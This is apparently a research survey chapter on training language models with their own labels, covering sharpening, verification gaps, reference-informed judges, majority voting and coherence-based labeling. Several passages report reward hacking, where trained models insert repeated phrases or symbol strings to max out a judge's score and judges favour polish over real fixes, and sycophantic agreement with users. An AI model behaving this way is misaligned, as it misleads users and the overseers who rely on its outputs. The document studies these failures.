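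This score is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest score is intractable in the worst case. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Since" 60% of the time and with "If" 40% of the time. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "Since" and 0.9 after "If." A model that always takes the most likely next word starts with "Since" and produces an answer with an overall probability of 0.30, missing the answer that starts with "If," which has a probability of 0.36. Sharpening draws many responses, keeps the most likely one and trains the model to produce it directly.

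The method can only reward responses that the model writes. Fifty draws will include the most likely response 92% of the time if its probability is one in 20, but only 5% of the time if its probability is one in 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of draws that grows with the average of $1/\pi(y^*)$, where $\pi(y^*)$ is the probability of the most likely response. Methods designed to explore unusual responses can avoid this requirement if the model has a suitable structure.

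Young describes sharpening as an explanation for tasks where the model can check an answer. That is one application, but the theorems guarantee only that training reaches the most probable response, which may not be right. In Young's linear model, sharpening is the case where $v_c = w$, and sharpening helps if more probable responses tend to be better.

This kind of judge repeats all of the generator's systematic errors. For example, a model answering two-choice questions might be right 70% of the time on 70% of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Complete sharpening on the judge's labels makes the model always give the answer it used to favor, which raises accuracy to 70%. It also makes the model wrong every time on the other 30% of questions, which it used to get right occasionally.

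Huang and colleagues tested the method by drawing 50 answers to each question and fine-tuning on the most likely one. Compared with taking the most likely word at each step, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on competition mathematics problems, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on the competition problems, give or take about 6 points. These figures are somewhat favorable because they come from the best point in each training run, and only from combinations of model and task that had already looked promising. In other cases, selecting by likelihood lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 did worse on school mathematics because short answers have higher probability, and selecting them cut out the written reasoning that the model needed.

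A third explanation, proposed in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, is that the rule for recognizing a good response is often simpler than the rule for writing one, so it can be learned from fewer examples. In one experiment, a small language model was trained directly on human preferences between summaries. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, its summaries won 49.7% of comparisons with human-written ones, and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. Training a reward model on the same preferences, and having it rank new summaries written by the directly trained model, raised the win rate to 59.3%. The reward model started from the same weights as the generator and saw no additional human labels. The paper also proves that the two methods would reach the same result if the reward model and the generator could represent the same functions and training were perfect, so at least one of those conditions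 must not have held. Of the explanations the paper considers for the difference, it finds the least evidence against the idea that judging is simpler to learn.

### Where models judge better, and where they don't

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the generation-verification gap for several families of base models. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and gave one verdict on each answer. The gap is the accuracy of the answers the model accepted minus the accuracy of all its answers. The researchers also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement in accuracy on each question by the largest improvement possible on that question.

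On mathematics, with judges that reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, while the absolute gap showed no such trend. Larger models give fewer wrong answers but catch a larger share of them. Some of the smallest models, along with Llama-2 7B, answered some questions correctly, but almost no method of judging improved their results. A judge therefore needs a certain level of ability before its labels are useful.

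The gap nearly vanished on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of them correctly, depending on size, and filtering never added as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues reason that a model either learned a fact or didn't, and that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Filtering can also fail when answers are easy to check. On small sudoku puzzles, where a few simple rules determine whether a solution is correct, Qwen-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles without filtering, but filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points.

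In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) seem to contradict the result on factual questions. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight models on ten paraphrases of each. All eight models could tell correct statements of the facts from incorrect ones before they could produce the answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to recognize them declined slowly and then leveled off.

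Commercial models show the same pattern for facts with little online coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for a Youden's index of 0.68. More reasoning made little difference.

Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their study, while Song and colleagues used the model's own. A model already rates its own mistakes as plausible, so its judge is more likely to accept them, which is another case of shared error. And if a model can recognize the right answer but never writes it, the judge has no correct response to select. A generation-verification gap measured on answers from elsewhere can therefore overstate what self-labeling will achieve. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement. They also used newer models that had already been through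 alignment tuning, which could account for some of the difference in results.

Their results support Young's premise that models hold information they don't act on, at least for facts. However, after further training changed the answer to one of the invented questions, models wrote the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If values behave similarly, which none of these studies tested, a judge could keep rewarding a standard that its developers had replaced.

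### A stronger judge, or the same one used better?

Sharma and colleagues objected in 2024 that the gains from AI feedback may come from using a critic that is stronger than the learner. If so, AI feedback mainly transfers ability from one model to another, and explaining the gains requires no theory of hidden values.

Song and colleagues' data show how much a stronger judge can matter. They had Qwen-2 models of four sizes judge their own and each other's answers to school mathematics problems. The table gives the improvement from filtering in percentage points, with the self-judging results in bold.

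| Generator | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | **0.6** | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | **2.8** | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | **2.0** | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | **2.3** |

Using the largest judge improved the three smaller generators 2.7 to 34 times as much as self-judging did. An experiment that trains a small model on a large model's labels therefore provides little evidence about self-labeling. This limitation applies to Lee and colleagues' most striking result, because they trained their smallest model on labels from their largest. Human raters found 88% of responses harmless after training on AI feedback, compared with 76% after training on human feedback and 64% for the starting model.

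The objection doesn't explain everything. All four models in the table gained from judging themselves, though the smallest gained very little. In Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment, the smallest labeler was the same size as the learner, though it had been trained to follow instructions and the learner to summarize Reddit posts. When this labeler scored responses directly during training, instead of through a reward model, the learner's win rate rose from 68% to 74%. In the helpful-dialogue experiment, the labeler and learner started as the same model, so the improvement there cannot come from a stronger critic. These learners wrote longer responses, which raters may favor, but the gains from AI feedback remained in a separate analysis that controlled for length.

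The same model can also judge an answer in more than one way. Song and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model for verdicts in three formats: the probability of the word "Correct," a yes-or-no verdict after reasoning, and a score after reasoning. Correlations between the verdicts ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed several of these tests usually worked better than using just one. Some of the disagreement is surely noise, but the result suggests that different prompts draw on partly different information in the same weights, as Young's theory requires.

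### Stories without correct answers

Motwani and colleagues tested self-judging on short stories, which, like most values and unlike mathematics, don't have right answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The learner wrote eight stories for each prompt. The judge compared them in pairs on one written criterion at a time, such as whether the plot had a clear structure, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half of the total weight.

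Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. Larger models gained more. On a benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, win rates against the starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. No stronger model supplied labels and no person ranked responses for training, although people did write the criteria. The choice of 100 steps also came from experiments that tracked overall story quality, which added a little outside information.

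These results are probably the best evidence that a model can improve on subjective tasks through its own judgments, but they depended heavily on how the judge was used. The same benchmark gave the following win rates against the starting model:

| Judge's task | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Score each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Compare pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

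Comparing pairs accounts for most of the improvement. A judge comparing two stories only has to put them in the right order, without keeping its scores consistent across all stories. On a health advice benchmark, however, adding criteria gradually mattered more than comparing pairs. Motwani and colleagues suggest that questions such as whether an answer lists all of a treatment's side effects are easier to score directly. Evaluators also disagreed on some results. On another story benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model in 59.2% of comparisons but gave its stories a slightly lower average score than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

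When the judge scored stories against a fixed list of criteria, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve. The trained model repeated phrases more often and sometimes inserted meaningless strings of symbols. When the model was trained on a single criterion, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined while the judge and its principle stayed the same.

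## Giving the labeler information that the learner lacks

The model that judged its own stories used only its weights, the stories and a list of criteria. Developers can also give a judge information specific to the example, such as a worked solution, a good response from another source, or the user's next message. The learner trains on the resulting labels but is never given that information.

This loosens the information limit on self-labeling. Labels $L$ that come only from the weights $W$ cannot contain more about desired behavior $T$ than the weights do. If the labeler also sees outside information $Z$, the limit becomes

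$$I(T;L) \le I(T; W, Z),$$

so the labels can include something that pretraining never supplied. The extra information also makes the labeler differ from the learner. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, point out that a reference solution in the labeler's prompt creates a gap to learn from, even when both copies have the same weights.

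### A second view that contains the first

In co-training, two classifiers label examples for each other. Here only the labeler provides labels, and it has all of the learner's information plus some that the learner lacks. Similarly, the greengrocer could cut each melon open before writing her note about it, then use the notes to correct how she judges melons by their skin.

Co-training assumes that each view is sufficient for the right answer. A correct reference usually makes the labeler's view sufficient, but the learner's may not be. Some rotten melons look perfect from the outside, and no number of notes will teach her to spot them by sight. Conditional independence isn't guaranteed either. The labeler also reads the learner's input, and with the same weights, so a fluent but wrong argument can mislead both, even when the labeler has the solution.

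Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, trace the idea to Vapnik and Vashist's 2009 theory of learning using privileged information. They also take a rule from robotics that the method works only if the learner can reconstruct what the labeler knew. In one project, a driving program learned from another program that saw the exact layout of the road. This worked because the learner could recover the layout from its camera.

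Here is a simple case where the learner can't do this. Suppose half of the people who ask for a pasta recipe are vegan but mention it only in a later message. A judge that sees this message gives the vegan recipe a 0.9 chance of being the better response for vegans and 0.1 for everyone else. The learner sees only the request, so its best prediction is 0.5 for everyone. However capable it is, its predictions will differ from the labels by an average of $I(L;Z \mid X)$, where $X$ is what the learner sees. Here that is 0.53 bits per label.

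*DemoPSD* (2026) describes what can happen if training continues anyway. The learner first moves toward the labeler's average prediction, which is useful. As it gets close, the remaining updates increasingly reflect individual references, and the learner starts to memorize which reference went with which prompt. Mathematics is a more favorable case because the answer follows from the problem, so a better learner could in principle reach the same verdict without the reference.

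### Training a verifier to work without the solution

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, apply this to finding errors in mathematical reasoning. A model often accepts its own plausible but wrong solution. With a reference solution beside it, the model no longer has to solve the problem to find the error, only to compare two solutions. Their method has four steps:

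1. The generator, Qwen3-8B, attempts a problem.
2. The labeler, a copy of the same model, sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution. With these it can judge the attempt and explain what is wrong more reliably.
3. The learner, another copy, sees only the problem and the attempt. Training moves its predictions for the verdict and explanation toward the labeler's. A separate reward favors verdicts that match the known answer.
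4. After training, the learner works as a verifier without references. The generator revises its solution using the verifier's feedback, for up to 20 rounds or until the verifier accepts.

Wu and Raghunathan tested this on competition problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. The generator's final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained copy as the verifier and 27.4% with the trained verifier, a relative gain of about a third. On a harder set of problems, which the generator had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%. They describe the overall gain as up to double.

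The gains were much larger on science questions. On the hardest set, the generator got 1.5% right without verification, 2.1% with plain self-verification and 21.0% with the trained verifier. On the easier set, the figures were 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4%. Self-verification was almost useless without training on reference-informed feedback. Some of the improvement may come from scientific knowledge the verifier picked up from the references, rather than from skill at checking.

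How the learner trained on the extra information also mattered. When Wu and Raghunathan fine-tuned a verifier on feedback written by the informed labeler, accuracy didn't improve. They suggest that the verifier had seen only the labeler's text during training, and made mistakes when it had to continue its own. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped slightly.

They then trained the generator itself, rewarding it when its revised answer was correct. The generator had already gone through standard reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. The table gives average accuracy over the two sets of mathematics problems.

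| Generator's training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The control in the second row used no reference solutions, yet it accounts for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts. Practice at revising seems to have helped more than better feedback did. The control still depended on outside information, because its reward came from known answers.

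### How much the reference itself adds

Zhang and colleagues' experiments point the same way. Zhang and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of a model scores each word of the learner's own answers. The frozen copy ran in a mode that allows long reasoning, while the learner answered directly. This already made them differ, even without a reference. Qwen3-1.7B, tested with reasoning switched on, gained the following on held-out mathematics problems:

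| What the labeler saw besides the problem | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 points |
| The answer to another problem | 1.7 points |
| The correct answer | 2.4 points |
| A polished solution | 3.1 points |
| A full record of the reasoning | 2.4 points |

Most of the gain came without any correct reference. The extra 1.3 points from the polished solution were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The content still mattered somewhat, since accuracy was about two points lower with a solution to a different problem than with the right one. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full reasoning added two points halfway through training, but by the end every version was worse than the starting model.

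Training with an informed labeler can also reduce accuracy. Robert and Qader report experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which reasoning models lost up to 17% of their accuracy. The proposed explanation is that a labeler given the answer has little use for words like "wait" and "maybe," so the learner stops using them and stops searching for the alternatives they signal. Zhang and colleagues found similar losses when the learner wrote long reasoning during training. They also tried ignoring or reducing the penalty on words like "wait" in the direct-answer setting, where training had helped. The learner used these words about as often as before, and accuracy didn't improve, so the explanation remains uncertain.

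Giving the labeler more information doesn't always help the learner, either. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues that Robert and Qader cite, the learner scored 63.0% on an exam benchmark when the labeler had no extra information, 59.5% when the labeler saw the final answer, and 71.3% when the labeler saw hints about the steps. The labeler was a stronger model than the learner, so the result may not carry over to self-labeling.

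### Reference responses for a preference judge

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct response, but a developer can still show the judge a good one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open models as judges, on five datasets of response pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o wrote the references. Average agreement with the human choices was:

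| Judge's prompt | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Detailed instructions | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The reference alone added 1.7 points, and more detailed instructions alone added 1.4. Combining the reference with instructions to check facts against it and compare how closely each response matched it added 6.8 points, which corresponds to a rise in Youden's index from about 0.45 to 0.58. The weakest judges tended to benefit most. Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate without a reference, gained only 0.3 points over the detailed instructions alone.

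A reference answer alone may help a judge little because the judge doesn't always rely on it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often relied on their prior beliefs instead. When the replacement matched those beliefs, they followed it almost perfectly. A shared error can therefore survive even when the judge has the correct answer in its prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence of the opposite problem, that judges move toward earlier scores in their prompts even when told to disregard them.

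Shi and colleagues used the method to train two models on 60,000 instructions, with references from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five responses to every instruction and compared all ten pairs. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train it on the best and worst responses. The table gives the models' scores against GPT-4's responses on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

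| Stage | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitating references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Or self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Showing the judge a reference improved the trained model by 2.3 to 5.6 points. Self-judging without references had already added 11.6 to 16.3 points, but those judges had outside information too, because they had just been trained on DeepSeek-V3's responses. Language models scored both benchmarks, so these results don't establish that people would prefer the trained models.

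### When the judge sees too little, or the wrong thing

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed what a judge saw while keeping its model and instructions the same. They introduce these experiments with an example in which a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't contain the answer. One of the passages gives a price per square foot, but the reply sounds careful, and a judge that sees only the reply finds nothing wrong.

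Three commercial models first checked claims with and without the relevant documents. Their Youden's indices were between 0.13 and 0.17 without the documents and between 0.55 and 0.59 with them. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the two performed almost equally well without the documents.

A reference answer didn't always make up for missing source material. On news summaries, the judge's index was 0.54 with the article and 0.10 with only a human-written reference summary. Giving the judge both lowered the index to 0.24. The judge often treated a correct sentence as unsupported, probably because the reference didn't mention the same fact. On questions with one right answer, the reference worked better than the source material, with an index of 0.84 against 0.70.

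When given a reference, Shi and colleagues' judges agreed with people slightly more often on summaries, which seems to conflict with this result. But a good example is more useful for ranking responses than for finding errors. Their judges had to choose the better of two summaries, while the judge in this experiment had to decide whether each sentence was wrong.

Kumar and colleagues also measured what happens when a generator acts on a poorly informed judge's reports. Two open models revised 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length or the use of certain words. Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements.

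| What the generator received | Requirements met after revision |
|---|---|
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Request to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of unmet requirements | 90% |

Given the uninformed judge's reports, the generator fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With no report, it fixed 98 and broke 56, so the reports made it break about six times as many without helping it fix more. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71%, then to 68%.

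Hiding the whole instruction is an extreme test, but a more realistic version had nearly as large an effect. When the judge saw the user's request without its formatting and length requirements, revision lowered the share of those requirements that were met by 8 points. Something similar could happen if a developer put the requirements in a system prompt and forgot to show it to the judge.

Seeing the task didn't always make a judge's reports helpful either. Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the arithmetic problems, but its reports still lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%. Asking the generator to revise without a report lowered accuracy much more, to 69%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and had all the relevant information, its reports improved results on instructions, factual questions and arithmetic by 6 to 16 points. These experiments revised responses without updating weights, but training on the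 same mistaken complaints would likely teach a learner to make similar changes.

### Corrections that models miss

Users sometimes point out an error in their next message, which gives a model information about that response at no extra cost to the developer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how useful such feedback is. They took 500 responses to difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model insert four kinds of error into each: reversed cause and effect, a missing essential detail, a swapped name, and an inverted logical condition. One omission turned a command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes every user.

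Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty responses. The table gives the share of errors they fixed with simulated user feedback of varying detail.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Without feedback, Gemini missed all four kinds of error at similar rates, from 11.5% of inverted conditions to 15.0% of omissions. In 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. The figures from real conversations are less reliable because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic ones.

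Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked whether a model is also worse at judging errors it can't fix on its own. Gemini compared pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Its judgments were still informative where the generator most needed help, but less so than elsewhere.

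The results were worse when Gemini judged its own revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, Gemini preferred that revision 54.4% of the time, with ties counted as mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, did about the same, at 54.6%. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, and the judges appear to have rewarded these. Training on these preferences could teach a model to polish its responses without fixing errors.

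Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains information that isn't in the model's weights. That may be true of some corrections, but telling the models only that something was wrong produced about a third of the improvement from full feedback. In those cases the models already had the information needed to fix the error but hadn't detected it. None of the experiments trained a model on the feedback.

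### Who supplies the extra information

All of these methods depend on information from outside the model, so they are only partly self-labeling. Self-trained verification needs a solution to every training problem. Shi and colleagues call their method "semi-self-improvement" because another model supplies the references. User feedback comes from people, even if they don't intend to label data.

A model can write its own reference, but this helps much less. With the simple comparison prompt, a self-written reference raised Shi and colleagues' average judge accuracy from 72.3% to 73.3%. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges improved when their own answers were right but got worse when those answers were wrong, because they then penalized correct responses. Methods that compare a model's answers on clean and biased versions of a prompt can create a difference without an outside reference,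 but they don't add new facts about the example.

Outside information can still be cheaper than human preference labels. DeepSeek-V3's 60,000 references cost about $40, and each was used in ten comparisons, for 600,000 judgments in all. For questions of value, though, suitable references may be hard to find, since one acceptable response doesn't show which others are acceptable. Similarly, user feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered corrections from real conversations, a model judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included requests like the one for a vegan recipe, which showed what that user wanted but not what most people would want.

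## Labels from agreement among a model's own answers

A developer without reference answers or user feedback can still get labels by comparing a model's answers with each other. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudolabel. Training then rewards every response that reached that answer.

Other methods vary the prompt. The developer might ask the same question plainly, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with a request for structured output, and keep the plain answer only if it matches the answer to another version. Or the developer can take the model's answer to a clean prompt and train the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains something that could bias it. For example, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 and ask for confirmation. A model that tends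 to agree with users might confirm this, yet correctly answer 7 when asked only for the divisor. The developer then uses 7 as the label for the user's prompt.

All of these methods rely on correct answers agreeing more often than wrong ones do. Dasgupta and colleagues' bound requires independent views, but repeated answers from one model are only separate draws from the same distribution. A vote among 64 answers identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably than a vote among four, so when that answer is wrong, the larger vote is more likely to select it.

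### Voting on two kinds of problem

Suppose a small model is given two kinds of math problem. On long sums, it answers correctly 40% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. The second kind invites a particular mistake. For example, a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h, and the model has to find the car's average speed. The correct answer is 48 km/h because the slower leg takes longer, but the model answers 50 half the time and 48 only 35% of the time.

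| | Long sums | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 40% | 35% |
| Share of the most common wrong answer | 15% | 50% |
| Chance that 64 votes pick the correct answer | about 99% | about 8% |
| Accuracy if training makes the model always give its most common answer | 100% | 0% |

If 70% of the problems are long sums, overall accuracy rises from 38.5% to 70%, even though the model can no longer solve any of the average-speed problems. Sharpening has a similar effect, but it picks the most probable full response, while voting adds up all the lines of reasoning that end in the same answer.

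Wrong labels can do less damage at first than this example suggests. Suppose the answers to a hard problem are so scattered that a wrong answer wins with only 20% of the votes, while the correct answer gets 10%. Training wrongly rewards the 20% and wrongly withholds a reward from the 10%, but it correctly withholds one from the other 70%. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call these correct rejections "lucky hits." Zuo and colleagues had already identified the effect in a voting method called TTRL.

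The rewards in this case are 70% accurate even though the label is wrong. Youden's index $J$ is still negative, because no correct response gets a reward and 22% of the wrong ones do. On any single problem, voting gives a $J$ of 1 if the most common answer is right and a negative $J$ if it is wrong. Training makes that answer more common either way.

Pan and colleagues tracked the accuracy of labels and rewards while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on competition mathematics with TTRL. About 70% of the labels were correct, and this did not improve during training, but the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. A correct label makes every reward based on it correct, so all the wrong rewards came from the other 30% of problems. In those problems, the share of responses with a wrong reward must have risen from roughly a sixth to two thirds. The model's answers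 had converged, so when a label was wrong, more responses matched it and were wrongly rewarded.

Their remedy, CoVerRL, has one model alternate between generator and verifier:

1. The generator answers a problem 32 times, and the vote picks a provisional label.
2. The verifier reads some of the solutions that reached this answer. Unless it accepts more than half of them, training skips the problem.
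3. The verifier trains to accept solutions with the winning answer and to reject a solution with the rarest answer.
4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the generator tries to correct it, and training rewards corrections that match the label.

The verifier's labels for rejection are fairly reliable, even though they come from the same vote, because the rarest answer is usually wrong. If the winning answer is right 75% of the time and the rarest never is, the verifier's labels have a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, for a $J$ of 0.8. The verifier also takes the reasoning as input, so it may detect errors that a count of final answers can't.

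The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Voting alone accounts for most of the improvement on first attempts, and the verifier adds about three points. For the smallest model, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% during training and reward accuracy stayed above 90%, though some of this presumably comes from skipping hard problems. Verification improved greatly in mathematics, from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, but the Llama model's verification got slightly worse on the science questions. A mistake that the model favors both when answering and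 when verifying still passes the filter. Peer-predictive training, which uses answers from other models, has some chance of catching it.

### What the agreeing answers have in common

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for knowledge in a model's internal activations instead of its written answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no." A probe reads the activations for each statement and estimates the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that it is true. Exactly one of them is true, so the probe trains to minimize

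$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Neither requires a label.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features do too. For example, a probe could answer "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all others. For "Are cats reptiles?" it would give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$. These values add up to one and express no uncertainty, so the loss is zero, just as it is for a probe that correctly answers "no."

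The feature the probe learns therefore depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. CCS first removes the most prominent difference, which is between the words "yes" and "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature might not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in experiments where the probe predicted some other feature. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, for instance in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

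Agreement across votes or paraphrases doesn't show whether an answer is true. True answers tend to agree with each other, but so do popular misconceptions and answers that please readers. For example, a judge that always prefers the more flattering response is perfectly consistent.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, narrowed the possibilities by requiring the labels of different examples to fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score

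$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when a pretrained model can infer each label from the others. Suppose one example asks whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and another whether writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Answering "true" to both fits a concept the model already has, so each label makes the other more likely. Answering "true" to one and "false" to the other doesn't. Counting contradictions keeps the search from labeling everything "true," including both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A." Without this term, the search almost always collapsed in that way on one dataset of preferences.

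The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns the label the model rates most likely given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions among the labels. It keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a poor set of labels. Starting with only wrong labels reduced the final accuracy moderately.

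Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on the labels. The tasks were to decide whether mathematical solutions were correct, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, and which of two Alpaca responses was more helpful and harmless. The CCS figures are for a probe, with the best layer and direction chosen in hindsight.

| Source of labels | Math solutions | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
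|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Internal coherence maximization | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| One human annotator per pair | – | – | 65.5% |

TruthfulQA is the most informative of these because its questions target common misconceptions. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the coherent labels mostly matched the truth rather than popular belief. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the Llama models had seen the benchmark during pretraining.

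They also compared these labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. The random-error labels did worse as worked examples in a prompt. This is surprising because random errors are the kind that do no lasting harm under Blum and Mitchell's theorem. The likely reason is that labels serve a different purpose in a prompt. They indicate which of the model's existing concepts it should apply, and a mistake that fits the model's own version of the concept doesn't obscure which concept is meant.

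If the model has no such concept, the method fails. Wen and colleagues used it to rank pairs of poems by a hidden rule, which was to prefer the poem that mentioned the sun, and accuracy was no better than chance. A developer's own standards could be equally hard to find if pretraining text rarely connects them with good behavior.

In their largest test, Wen and colleagues had pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses this way, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained an assistant against that reward model. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for math and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the result doesn't establish that people would find the two assistants equally good. People also still chose the criterion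 for the labels, which was whether one response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other, and Wen and colleagues think people are still needed to check that the model interprets such instructions as intended.

### What coherence guarantees

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model. In their example, a model chooses one sauce for burgers and one for fries. It gives a probability of 30% to mayonnaise on both. The other 70% is split evenly among the four pairs that combine mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. If each question is decided separately, mayonnaise loses both, with 30% against 35% for mustard on burgers and 35% for ketchup on fries. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, because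 each of the other four has only 17.5%. The most coherent set of answers can therefore exclude the most popular answer to a single question.

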